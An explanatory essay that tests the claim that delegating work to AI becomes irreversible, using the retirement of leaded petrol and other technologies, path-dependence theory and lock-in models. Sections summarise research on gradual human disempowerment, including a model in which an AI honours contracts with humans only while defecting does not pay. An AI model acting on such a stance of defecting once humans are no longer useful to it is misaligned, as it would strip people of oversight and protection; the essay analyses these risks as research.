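# Retired technologies as evidence on whether delegation to AI can be reversed

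## The claim that delegation to AI cannot be undone, and the historical reply

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system tasks or decisions that people or human institutions used to handle, such as screening job applicants, choosing suppliers or drafting laws. Some researchers warn that once societies hand over enough of this work, they will be unable to take it back. Sceptics answer that societies have given up deeply embedded technologies before. Governments took the lead out of petrol, phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer) and banned asbestos. Several countries closed nuclear power stations or replaced electronic voting machines with paper ballots, and airlines retired Concorde, the supersonic passenger jet, in 2003.

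People disagree about whether societies could still retire AI from important work after it had become entrenched there. A technology is entrenched when other equipment, skills, laws and habits depend on it, which makes removing it difficult. It is retired when its normal use ends, in one country or worldwide, through a ban, a phase-out in announced steps or a withdrawal by its operator. Both sides tend to argue from general statements about technology, some much stronger than others.

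### Three claims that sound alike

The strongest version of the claim is that societies never abandon a useful technology. Godin (2015), in a short blog post titled *The technology ratchet*, wrote that a useful technology which a culture has successfully adopted "won't be abandoned. Ever." He gives the examples that few readers went back to scrolls after books, and that nobody uninstalls air conditioning. The manifesto of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, also describes a "ratchet of progress" that turns only one way. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes it in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a technology ethicist at UMass Boston calls this kind of claim misleading and a new version of an old technological determinism.

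Godin allows two exceptions, top-down force and replacement by a better alternative. A ban is top-down force, so neither leaded petrol nor asbestos contradicts him. Concorde might, but a defender of the ratchet claim can reply that no culture really "adopted" an aircraft most people never boarded. The two exceptions and this reply make the claim hard to refute. The claim also leaves open the main question for AI, which is whether top-down force would work.

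A more modest claim is that societies abandon a technology only when something better replaces it. Rogers (2025), in *Emphasizing Deliberation and Critical Thinking in an AI Hype World*, hedges this claim, saying that technologies have "mostly" gone when better ones came along. Her examples are the videotape formats VHS and Betamax. The tapes disappeared but people kept watching films at home, which shows why it matters to distinguish a technology's function, meaning what people use it to do, from the device or substance that does it. A substitute is another way to perform the function, whether equal, worse or more expensive. A fallback is a substitute that the technology had displaced, as paper ballots are for a voting machine.

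Rogers doubts that a ban on AI could succeed, and thinks that its benefits, such as help with grammar for researchers who write in a second language, probably cannot be given up now. The history she cites supports that conclusion only if retiring a technology requires a better substitute. For most work that AI takes over, the people who used to do it are a fallback at the start, though they may be slower and more expensive. Whether a slower, more expensive fallback is enough to make retirement possible is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the history of videotape.

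The delegation claim is about AI and does not depend on the other two. Someone could believe that societies regularly retire technologies, often at a loss, and still expect AI to be an exception because of what it replaces.

### Why AI might be the exception

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue for that exception in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment*, without assuming a sudden jump in capability or a plot by machines. They say economies, cultures and states serve people, though imperfectly, partly because people vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. They think the larger reason is that these systems cannot run without human labour and thought, and so have to keep the people who supply it alive, educated and reasonably willing. AI that does the work better or more cheaply would end this dependence, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a large economy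 or state without it.

The economic mechanism is the loss of wages. People earn money by working and influence what firms produce by what they buy. In the US, labour receives about 60% of output, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. If AI does the work, most people lose their income and, with it, that influence. Firms would automate even where managers had doubts, because competitors that automated would undercut them, and because a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop training for an occupation once they expect machines to take it over, before the machines can do the job. For the question of reversal, this may be the most important step in the economic argument, because the supply of trained people to fall back on starts shrinking early.

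The account of culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it used to die out with them, which limited the harm. The harm from ideas that AI systems produce, select and pass on among themselves would have no such limit. States depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom can refuse an order. The argument about states at least has an existing comparison in "rentier" states, which live on oil revenue more than on taxes and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. A government living on taxes from AI companies, with automated police and administration, would have even less reason to listen to its citizens.

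Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, the economy and culture cannot simply rescue one another, because every repair relies on an institution under the same pressure. The state could tax AI profits and pay everybody an income, but citizens who once funded the government would then depend on it, giving it economic leverage over them just as it needed them less. If the state instead polices AI-driven culture, it gains power over what citizens read and hear. Companies that profit from automation can also spend those profits on lobbying and on influencing public opinion.

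The argument covers the direction of these pressures much more than their size. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had earlier suggested, as a "weak guess", that thinking about AI risk suffers from a habit in which "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". That complaint seems to apply here. Competition pushes firms towards automation, but firms also obey labour laws that cost them money, and we need numbers to know which effect is stronger.

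Kulveit and colleagues write that the process could lead to an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, and *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML that July, keeps the phrase. The word "effectively" is important because in their scenario people still vote, politicians still nominally decide, and the law may well allow a government to switch the systems off. But the process erodes the means of correcting course. The citizens who would have to insist on a shutdown no longer have labour to withhold or taxes that the state needs, and the officials cannot check the advice they receive without asking another AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe the end state as one from which recovery may be impossible, but hold that people can still intervene today. Their claim therefore concerns a later condition, past a tipping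 point that nobody has located, and they list the tipping points among their open research questions.

They are also pessimistic about simply limiting AI by law. The more value people give up under a limit, the stronger their incentive to evade it, and a country that abstains alone may fall behind the others. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

The formal right to take a function back is therefore a poor measure of reversibility. Delegation is reversible in practice if the function can be taken back at a bearable cost and in useful time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a similar idea, a "reversibility threshold" past which rebuilding human expertise would take so much investment over so long a period that an institution would rationally keep the AI it already runs, even though nobody forbids the reversal.

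*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a related result in a bargaining model, where an AI's gains from trading with humans fall to zero as it stops depending on them. Property rights and contracts then stop protecting people, because the AI keeps to them only while continued trade is worth more to it than defecting. The model assumes that the AI has interests of its own. This is a stronger assumption than Kulveit and colleagues make in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which assumes only that firms and governments follow their incentives.

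### What the historical examples refute

Morrison (2025), a novelist, argued in the online magazine UnHerd that people have given up technologies many times. Asbestos was called a "magic mineral" until doctors linked it to lung cancer and governments banned it. Leaded petrol improved engine performance but harmed the nervous system, and filling stations worldwide had stopped selling it by 2021. Concorde halved the flight time from Europe to the United States, but its operators retired it after a fatal crash. He also lists London's battery-powered taxis of 1897, human cloning, thalidomide, genetically modified crops and the Apollo moon rockets.

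How much this proves depends on which claim it is aimed at. Write $T$ for the useful technologies that some society has adopted, $R(x)$ for "society retires $x$" and $S(x)$ for "a better substitute for $x$ is at hand". Then:

- The ratchet claim, without Godin's exceptions, is $\forall x \in T:\ \neg R(x)$. One retired technology refutes it.
- The substitute claim is $\forall x \in T:\ R(x) \Rightarrow S(x)$. Refuting it takes a technology that society retired with nothing better available. Rogers's "mostly" would survive even that.
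- The delegation claim is $\neg R(a)$ for one particular $a$, widespread delegation to AI. No list of other technologies can refute it, however long the list.

Morrison's examples disprove the claim that societies never retire entrenched technologies. They do not show that societies *usually* can, because that would require counting the technologies they kept as well, and a writer looking for retirements will find them. Nor do they show that societies could do the same with AI, since the conditions that made the earlier retirements possible would have to hold for AI too.

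The examples also vary in relevance. The electric taxis lasted two years, broke down often and were slower than horses, so people had little reason to depend on them. Human cloning never came into use. Leaded petrol and asbestos are much better cases because, all over the world, engines relied on leaded petrol and buildings contained asbestos.

Other versions of the historical reply have the same mixture. Lovely, in The Guardian, cites the treaty against CFCs and the restrictions on nuclear power, but also cloning and the many abandoned nuclear weapons programmes. Grace lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical worries have slowed, and infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have gained a lot from pursuing a technology but held back because of the harm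 it would do to others.

These are mostly cases of restraint before adoption, which is easier in one respect because nobody has to rebuild anything. Lovely himself notes that fossil fuels supply 82% of the world's energy, whereas nobody yet depends on a hypothetical human-level AI. That is a decent argument for declining to build such a system, but it gives little reason to expect that firms and ministries could give up AI they have already organised their work around. The precedents may not carry over even for restraint. Matthijs Maas, whose long list of unbuilt and abandoned technologies appears in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), warns that several factors that helped in the past look weak or absent for AI, including public aversion, a single institution in charge of the technology, and a long development path with no profitable products along the way.

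Morrison also argues that large language models were failing anyway and that companies which had replaced staff with AI were hiring people again. The claim about failure rests on the state of the technology in mid-2025, and it does not address the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, which begins with AI that outcompetes people. The rehiring is more interesting because it suggests that firms can reverse a delegation early on, while people who know the job are still available to hire.

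### A device, its function and the power to decide

"Taking AI back" can mean removing the AI system, doing its job some other way, or keeping the power to decide whether to do either. A society could succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

Removal is the simplest to describe, but "reversible" can refer to either the task or the assignment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies it to the task, classing an executed trade, a deleted database and a sent email as irreversible, and a draft email as reversible. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, applies it to the assignment, which is reversible if the team can give the work back to a person "without friction or stigma". An office could revoke an AI agent's access to its email and still be unable to recall the messages the agent had sent. *HAIF* also warns that pressure to produce leads organisations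 to ratchet delegation upward, which is Godin's image applied to a single workplace.

Removing the system does not bring the function back. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this with a human capability $H$ and a rate of delegation $D$, both between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

The first term is learning, which requires practice (a low $D$) and some existing skill to build on. The second is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The paper concludes that when $H$ approaches zero, even complete removal of the AI cannot restore the skill. This is slightly stronger than the equation supports, because with the AI gone, $D = 0$, and recovery from no skill is impossible only if $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero. If $\varepsilon$ is merely small, going from no skill to half of full capability takes roughly $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\alpha$,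 which for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ is about seven times the model's basic learning time $1/\alpha$. The skill then returns slowly, and whether the loss is reversible in practice depends on how long people can do without it.

Morrison cites the Saturn V moon rocket as proof that technologies can go away, reporting that NASA no longer has the tooling and manufacturing capability that produced the rocket's engines. But this is equally a case of an organisation losing a skill it had stopped using. If people lose their skills in the same way while AI does the work, delegation will be harder to reverse.

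The power to decide is a separate issue. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset goals, and argues that many individually sensible local delegations could together erode that capacity until it is lost. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. People may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement, and anyone who claims that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain how each of these would fail.

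The old retirements differ most from the case Kulveit and colleagues describe in that the people who decided on them did not depend on the technology to make the decision. A government that had allowed leaded petrol for decades could still legislate against it, and an airline that had flown Concorde for a generation could still ground it. Industries do fight their own retirement, and tobacco companies spent decades buying influence over policy and public opinion, but the officials they lobbied did not need tobacco to draft or interpret the law.

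## How a technology becomes hard to remove

Over half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. The British engineer George Stephenson brought that width to the early railways because he had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle, but engineers since then have mostly preferred wider track. Puffert's *Path Dependence* uses the case to explain path dependence, which means that an outcome depends on earlier choices as well as present conditions.

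The simplest reason for an old technology to survive is sunk capital, money already spent on equipment that the owner cannot get back. An owner compares the cost of running the old machine with the cost of buying and running a new one. If the old machine costs 60 a year to run, and a new one would cost 40 to run plus 30 to pay off, the owner keeps the old one. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence because it ends when the machine wears out. All the gauge-specific railway equipment from the early nineteenth century wore out long ago, so sunk capital cannot explain why the gauge is still in use.

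Complementary equipment also makes a technology hard to remove. A railway's track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit the part that remains. Since the railway almost never replaces both at once, the gauge stays the same even after all the original equipment is gone.

The gauge also spread, because trains could run straight through between lines that shared it. New lines nearly always copied the gauge of the line they joined, even where their engineers wanted a different one. Economists say a technology has increasing returns to adoption when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Increasing returns can also come from learning, as manufacturers who make more of a product find ways to make it better and cheaper.

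Trained skills also make a technology hard to remove. In the economist Paul David's 1985 account of the QWERTY keyboard, typing schools and manuals first taught eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY machines. Offices bought QWERTY because they could hire people trained on it, and learners chose QWERTY because offices had it. A skill can outlast any typewriter because each generation teaches it to the next. Meanwhile, people lose their skill in the method the technology replaced, as *The enrichment paradox* assumes of people who delegate to AI.

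Legal rules and organisational habits can also make a technology hard to remove. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares the codes and information channels inside an organisation to long-lived capital equipment. He also stresses the shared expectations that let people coordinate without direction. A building code written around one material works in a similar way, because architects, suppliers and insurers can each expect the others to use that material. Politicians may also make an arrangement hard to change on purpose. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, report a suggestion by the economist Oliver Williamson that arrangements that are costly to alter can bind the parties to a political bargain.

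Lastly, some people want the technology to continue and may resist its retirement. Koretsky, Stegmaier and colleagues (2023) point out in *Technologies in Decline* that these people include vulnerable communities as well as powerful companies.

A technology is harder to remove when these sources of entrenchment combine. If its parts have to fit together and users benefit from all using the same technology, changing gradually is impractical, and changing quickly is expensive because so many people have to switch at once.

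### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described a dilemma in controlling technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society could still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, most of which is about what to do instead of trying to predict a technology's effects.

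Collingridge believed that people will make mistakes about technology whatever they do, so he advised choosing options that let them discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. He called the expense of correcting a mistake the "control cost". Where nobody can estimate it, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice turns out to be wrong. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options available so that they never depend on just one.

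This made him suspicious of large technologies. He looked at system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle, and identified these warning signs: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Large units can bring economies of scale once they are running, but if building them was a mistake, the same features make correcting it slow and expensive. A system of many small units is somewhat less efficient but easier to change.

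He also described how planners can create the dependence they believe they are only forecasting. In what he called the hedging circle, energy planners assume high growth in demand because running short seems the worst error. They build large power stations to match, consumers get used to the plentiful supply, and demand rises. The forecast then looks correct, and building a smaller or more varied system looks as though it would have been reckless.

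Competition and expertise can narrow the options further. Firms or countries may compete so hard to perfect one design that nobody explores another. Experts who work for the organisations behind a technology tend to be too optimistic about it, and a few of them can dominate a field. Genus and Stirling cite the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a wrong threshold for safe exposure.

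Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never worked out how to identify the people a technology affects, or how to give them influence against powerful interests. His preference for small steps is also hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change that seem to need fast, large ones. His advice is less helpful for retiring a technology, because most of it is useful before a society commits itself. He did want public scrutiny to continue after that, and accepted that it might sometimes mean reversing deep commitments. But a government facing an entrenched technology also needs to know what it would take to get people to stop using it.

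### A model of lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur offered a way to think about this in a model that he published in its final form in 1989. In the earlier version, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, has people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Someone who prefers A gets $a_R + r n_A$ from choosing it and $b_R + r n_B$ from choosing B, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count earlier adopters and $r$ is the gain from each one. That person will defect to B once

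$$n_B - n_A > \frac{a_R - b_R}{r}$$

Lock-in here means that users stay with a technology because others use it or because leaving is expensive or difficult, even if an alternative would serve them better. Puffert illustrates how it happens with an example in which each adopter starts with a payoff of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other. A technology's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have adopted it, so the gain per adopter is $r = 0.1$. The threshold for lock-in is therefore a lead of 20 adopters. Until one technology reaches it, the lead rises and falls with the random order in which adopters arrive. After that, everyone picks the leader, and its lead can only grow. Lock-in takes a little over 400 adoptions on average, and either technology is equally likely to win.

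In Arthur's model, adopters choose once and keep what they chose. To study retirement, we have to let them switch, and let each user's payoff depend on how many people use the same technology now. The payoff is $a + rn$, where $n$ is the number of current users. Suppose there are 100 users and $r = 0.1$. The incumbent technology has $a = 5$ and 90 users, and the rival has $a = 8$ and 10 users.

| Users on the incumbent | Payoff on the incumbent | Payoff on the rival |
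|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 8 |
| 90 | 14 | 9 |
| 65 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 40 | 9 | 14 |
| 0 | 5 | 18 |

At the starting point, each user of the incumbent technology gets a benefit of 14. Anyone who switched alone would get about 9, so nobody switches, even though everyone would be better off if they all used the rival. Each of the 100 users would then get 18, compared with 15 if they all used the incumbent.

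Suppose the government charges each incumbent user slightly more than 5. The incumbent is then worth less than 9, and people start to leave. Each departure lowers the incumbent's payoff by 0.1 and raises the rival's by 0.1, which makes the next departure more attractive. Once fewer than 65 users remain, the rival has the higher payoff even without the charge, so the government can abolish the charge and the rest will still leave. This fits Arthur's conclusion about policy, that a small subsidy to the losing technology achieves nothing while a large one moves the whole market to it.

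Even without a charge, if 26 incumbent users agreed to move together, the other 64 would have reason to follow. But the first movers' payoff would drop from 14 to 11.6, and they would not be better off than before until more than 60 people were using the rival. So even a change that eventually benefits everyone leaves people worse off during the transition, when they may well demand that it stop.

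Collective action can therefore break lock-in, and the retirement can then become locked in too. Once everyone uses the rival, a person who returned to the old technology alone would get about 5 instead of 18. It would take a charge of about 13 to make people return, compared with the charge of 5 that made them leave.

The new arrangement does not have to be better for its users. If the rival has $a = 3$ instead of 8, a charge above 10 will still make everyone leave the incumbent. They end up with 13 instead of the 15 they could have had, and still nobody wants to go back alone. Society may nevertheless be better off if the incumbent was poisoning bystanders.

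The model is very simple. It leaves out switching costs such as sunk capital and retraining, which would raise the necessary charge. It also assumes that the rival already has enough suppliers and instructors to take on many people at once.

### How common is bad lock-in?

Arthur thought that many inferior technologies had survived this way in real economies, and he called QWERTY "manifestly inefficient" for modern touch typing. David had repeated a claim that a typist who retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard would recover the cost within ten days of starting. Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed the evidence in 1990 and found the experiments behind such claims dubious. The ergonomic studies they cited gave Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent at most, and the experiments they trusted suggested that retraining would never recover its cost.

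In their 1995 paper they also attacked the theory by asking what "inferior" means. Sometimes an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when two equally good standards compete and one happens to win. Sometimes a choice looks bad in hindsight but nobody could have known better at the time, an outcome they call "regrettable and costly to change" but not inefficient. In their view, lock-in is a real failure only if people knew of a better, feasible path and did not take it. They think this remediable kind of lock-in is rare, because people who stand to gain from an improvement will pay to bring it about.

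Liebowitz and Margolis test the idea on another of Arthur's examples. Technology A gives its first ten adopters a payoff of 10 each, and the payoff rises by 1 for each further group of ten. Technology B's payoff starts at 4 and rises by 3. If people look only at their immediate payoff, all of them choose A. But 100 adopters would collect a total of 1,450 from A and 1,750 from B. (Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090 for B, apparently by counting one step too many.) Whoever owned B could therefore sell it at a loss to early adopters and recover the money from later ones. A can still win if adopters know only their current payoffs. But Liebowitz and Margolis would count that as a remediable failure only if somebody knew that B was better and still failed to profit from that knowledge.

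Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case is the contest between videotape formats. Sony's Betamax reached the market in April 1975 and had almost no competition in the US for two years. Its rival, VHS, used a larger cassette that held more tape, and in the summer of 1977 RCA began selling a VHS machine that recorded for four hours. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Beta by more than two to one in the US. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that buyers abandoned the established format because VHS did what they wanted. The case is decent evidence that an early lead is not decisive, but weaker evidence about entrenchment, because after two years of sales in a new market, few people had a reason to stay with Beta.

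Defenders of path dependence mostly reply that remediable error was never their main subject. David, in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, argues that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. Puffert adds that the typical cases involve people who could not foresee the payoffs and so could not steer towards the better outcome. He also thinks the QWERTY question is still open, because Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with David's point about typing schools. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but did not show that any did so when it mattered. Puffert regards Britain's "coal wagon problem" as a strong example of inefficiency. But Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, called David's later response to his critics "surprisingly weak and tentative".

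Liebowitz and Margolis seem right that survival alone does not prove lock-in to something worse, since people may keep a technology because they like it. But their argument concerns whether users are stuck with a bad choice, and a technology can be hard to remove without being bad for its users. The argument also relies on somebody being able to collect money from those who would benefit. The maker of a cleaner fuel can charge drivers, but it cannot easily charge everyone else who breathes the air. Finally, the empirical claim covers only private markets, which leaves out much of what governments do. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) wrote that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

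### Why decline is not innovation in reverse

Koretsky and colleagues argue that ending a technology takes different skills and interventions from launching one. They reject the model's picture of retirement as adoption in reverse, with users leaving by the same mechanism that brought them in. Ending a technology also creates losers whom somebody has to deal with. It leaves things behind, such as nuclear waste that needs looking after long after the power station has closed, and a few special uses may continue after general use has ended.

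Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser (2014) argue in *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem* that a government which ends a technology also has to end the policies that supported it, and usually has to set up new ones to manage the exit and its aftermath. The new policies may last longer than the old ones. For instance, the worldwide ban on the pesticide DDT in farming still allows its use against disease-carrying insects, so somebody has to keep administering the exception.

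Their main case is the incandescent light bulb, which the European Union phased out from 2009. The EU first stopped sales of ordinary 100-watt bulbs, then lowered the permitted wattage in steps until September 2012. This retirement was comparatively easy because many efficient bulbs were already on sale, and the European lamp manufacturers' federation had considered proposing a phase-out before any regulation existed. Companies that make both the old product and its replacement presumably have less reason to oppose a phase-out.

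Even a successful decline may not last. Koretsky and colleagues describe decline as neither linear nor irreversible, and use "zombie technology" for a technology that strong interests push back into the market after a phase-out has begun. In the model, users stay on the rival after the charge ends, but there are two ways the incumbent can return. First, the government may abolish the charge too early. If 70 of the 100 users are still on the incumbent at that point, they get 12 and the users of the rival get 11, so people drift back. Second, something outside the model may change what the technologies are worth. Koretsky and colleagues mention coal mines that reopened in Europe because of the war in Ukraine. Reopening a mine makes far more sense if the power stations that burned its coal are still standing.

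## Leaded petrol: replacing an additive in every engine

By the 1970s almost all the petrol sold in the world contained tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking. Knocking is the noise of fuel igniting too early in the cylinder. This early ignition reduces efficiency and damages the engine, as Sutton explains in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knocking.

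Octane matters because an engine gets more work out of its fuel if the piston squeezes the mixture harder before it ignites, but harder squeezing also makes knocking more likely. In the textbook version of a petrol engine, the share of the fuel's heat that becomes work is

$$\eta = 1 - r^{-0.4}$$

where $r$ is the compression ratio, the factor by which the piston shrinks the mixture. Raising $r$ from 4 to 8 raises the share from 43% to 56%. Real engines fall well short of both numbers, but they too gain from compression.

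Refiners could raise petrol's octane by adding lead instead of buying equipment to do it. Car makers built engines for high-octane fuel, and drivers liked the extra power, but those engines ran badly on lower-octane petrol. Some older engines also needed a little lead to protect their valve seats, the surfaces that the valves close against.

### The alternatives people knew about

A General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, discovered the anti-knock effect of tetraethyl lead on 9 December 1921. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that the researchers, led by Charles Kettering and Thomas Midgley, had already found other additives, and that lead was not technically the best of them. But it was cheap, costing about a cent per gallon of petrol.

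Ethanol was the best-known alternative to lead. Blends of 10 to 30% ethanol in petrol prevent knocking as effectively as lead and need no change to the engine, according to Kovarik's *Henry Ford, Charles Kettering and the Fuel of the Future*. Less than two months before the discovery, Midgley drove a high-compression Chevrolet from Dayton to Indianapolis on a 30% blend, as Kitman (2016) recounts in *The War Against Ethanol, Part II*. British drivers bought an alcohol fuel called Discol from the 1930s through the 1960s, according to Environmental History's *Special motives for new fuels*. Kettering at first saw lead as a step towards ethanol. Company documents cited in Kovarik's (1994) *Charles F. Kettering and the Development of Tetraethyl Lead* suggest that he wanted higher-compression engines on the road before oil ran short, so that they could switch to ethanol later; but oil turned out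 to be plentiful.

Ethanol was more expensive than petrol and too little of it was available, as Engadget's *Hitting the Books* points out. In 1923 Midgley expected leaded petrol to take a fifth of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or $36 million a year, which implies a total market of 6 billion gallons a year. Blending 10% ethanol into all of it would have taken 600 million gallons of ethanol a year, compared with about 18,000 tonnes of tetraethyl lead at 3 grams a gallon.

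The industry nevertheless claimed that there was no substitute. It needed the argument because in October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died of severe lead poisoning within a week, some of them hallucinating and violent. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. In April 1925, Midgley told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material known to science that could do the job. In 1926 the US Public Health Service concluded that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat to the public, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained it.

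Leaded petrol is an awkward case for Collingridge's dilemma, because the warnings came early. Scientists from Harvard, Yale and MIT warned General Motors before the first sale, and in 1924 few engines depended on lead. But independent evidence about low doses was missing, partly because a contract let General Motors control the results of the government's animal tests.

### How the converter changed what cars needed

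The US began retiring leaded petrol mainly because of other pollutants. Under the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, car makers began fitting catalytic converters, which remove carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Lead destroys the converters, so in 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required cars fitted with them to use unleaded petrol, starting with the 1975 models. The agency also made filling stations offer unleaded petrol and made car makers fit fuel inlets that only an unleaded nozzle would enter (Newell and Rogers, 2003, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*).

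Until then, complementary equipment had helped to keep lead in use. Now every new car needed unleaded petrol, and demand for leaded petrol fell as owners scrapped their old cars, without anyone having to convert one. Some drivers still put leaded petrol into cars built for unleaded, which ruined the catalytic converter. They had an incentive to do so, since leaded was about 7 cents a gallon cheaper at the pump in the mid-1980s.

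Limits on refineries sped this up. Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that the limits accounted for about 36% of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988, over half a million tons. Most of the fall came from replacing cars, but the limits helped lead use drop by 1981 to a level that scrapping old cars alone would not have reached until around 1987.

### Trading the right to use lead

The first limits, from October 1979, restricted large refiners to an average of 0.8 grams of lead per gallon across all their petrol. A refiner that made half its petrol unleaded could still put 1.6 grams into each leaded gallon. The EPA designed the rule this way to get refiners to make more unleaded.

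In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead. Lead additive makers argued that lead was on its way out anyway, and small refiners said they could not comply in time. Most of the refining industry supported the change at first. But several large companies had already bought the equipment to replace lead, and realised they would do better if the rules stayed and their smaller competitors lost their exemptions. *Leading the Charge*, a political history of the programme, attributes the industry's change of mind to these companies' interest in keeping the rules and to public opposition to deregulation. New evidence that lead harmed children also made the administration's position hard to defend.

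In 1982 the EPA instead tightened the rules and let refineries trade the right to use lead. The new limit was an average of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. If two refineries made the same amount of petrol, one could use 0.6 grams per gallon and the other 1.6, with the second paying the first for the difference. The limit fell to 0.5 grams during 1985 and 0.1 grams in 1986. Refiners that cut lead early could bank the unused amount and use it until the end of 1987. They banked 10.6 billion grams, more than the EPA had expected.

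Traded rights rose from about 7% of the lead used in mid-1983 to over 50% in mid-1987. *Transaction Costs and Tradable Permit Markets* (Kerr and Maré, 1998) found that refineries generally traded efficiently, though less often where trading was likely to be expensive. Estimates that the programme saved hundreds of millions of dollars rely partly on anecdotal prices, because the EPA never collected comprehensive price data. The evidence about investment is better. *Policy Induced Technology Adoption* (Newell and Kerr, 2003) followed US refineries from 1971 to 1995 and found that trading made the adoption of new refining technology more efficient. According to Newell and Rogers's summary of the study, stricter limits led more refineries to invest, and under trading the investment shifted towards those that could replace lead cheaply.

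The programme also had a loophole that partly revived ethanol's old role. A filling station that mixed 10 gallons of alcohol into 90 gallons of petrol at the limit of 1.1 grams per gallon had 100 gallons containing 99 grams of lead. The limit allowed 110 grams, so the station could sell the unused allowance of 11 grams. The EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries, but about 600 of these blenders also reported. Their reports were full of errors, which slowed enforcement, though blending may also have been a cheap way to reduce lead.

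### What replaced lead, and at what cost

Refiners replaced about 40% of the lost octane through isomerisation, which rearranges petrol molecules into shapes that resist knocking. Other refinery processes supplied most of another 30%, and additives such as MTBE supplied about a third.

The EPA estimated in 1985 that the 0.1-gram limit would cost $608 million in 1986, in 1983 dollars. It estimated the benefits at $600 million from better child health, $900 million from lower car maintenance, $200 million from better fuel economy and $222 million from reductions in other pollutants. Together these were about three times the cost, without counting over $5 billion a year from lower blood pressure. Wholesale prices and the price of lead credits suggested that leaded petrol was less than 2 cents a gallon cheaper to make.

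These were forecasts, and the child-health figure covered only medical treatment and extra schooling for children with more than 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. A later review, *Positive outcomes from U.S. lead regulations*, concludes that most American children born in the last two decades have been exposed to far less lead than earlier generations, although the improvement is unequal across demographic groups. It attributes the improvement to controls on smelters and refineries as well as to the end of leaded petrol.

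The EPA did not completely ban leaded petrol in the 1980s, mainly because it believed that older engines designed for leaded petrol needed about 0.1 grams of lead per gallon. It had calculated that a complete ban in 1988 would cost refiners another $149 million and bring at least $193 million in benefits. It even refused to give refiners credits for going below 0.1 grams, so that they would have no incentive to sell leaded petrol with too little lead. The ban came in 1996, when almost no lead was left in use.

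Kovarik reports in *ETHYL* that ethanol has replaced MTBE in places such as California, where people blame MTBE for contaminating water supplies. European refiners still use both, according to Fakti.bg's *Why leaded gasoline is no longer used*. Substitutes for CFCs also did a different kind of harm from the chemicals they replaced. But replacing MTBE was a much smaller task than replacing lead, since refiners had several other sources of octane by then.

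### The remaining countries

In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. That year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and its partners began a campaign to end its use, which went on to support 86 countries. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), the campaign provided technical help, invested in refinery upgrades and overcame resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. In Ghana it publicised tests that found high levels of lead in people's blood. Ipieca's *The global end of leaded petrol* notes that the oil industry association was a founding member of the campaign, so part of the industry was helping to retire its own product.

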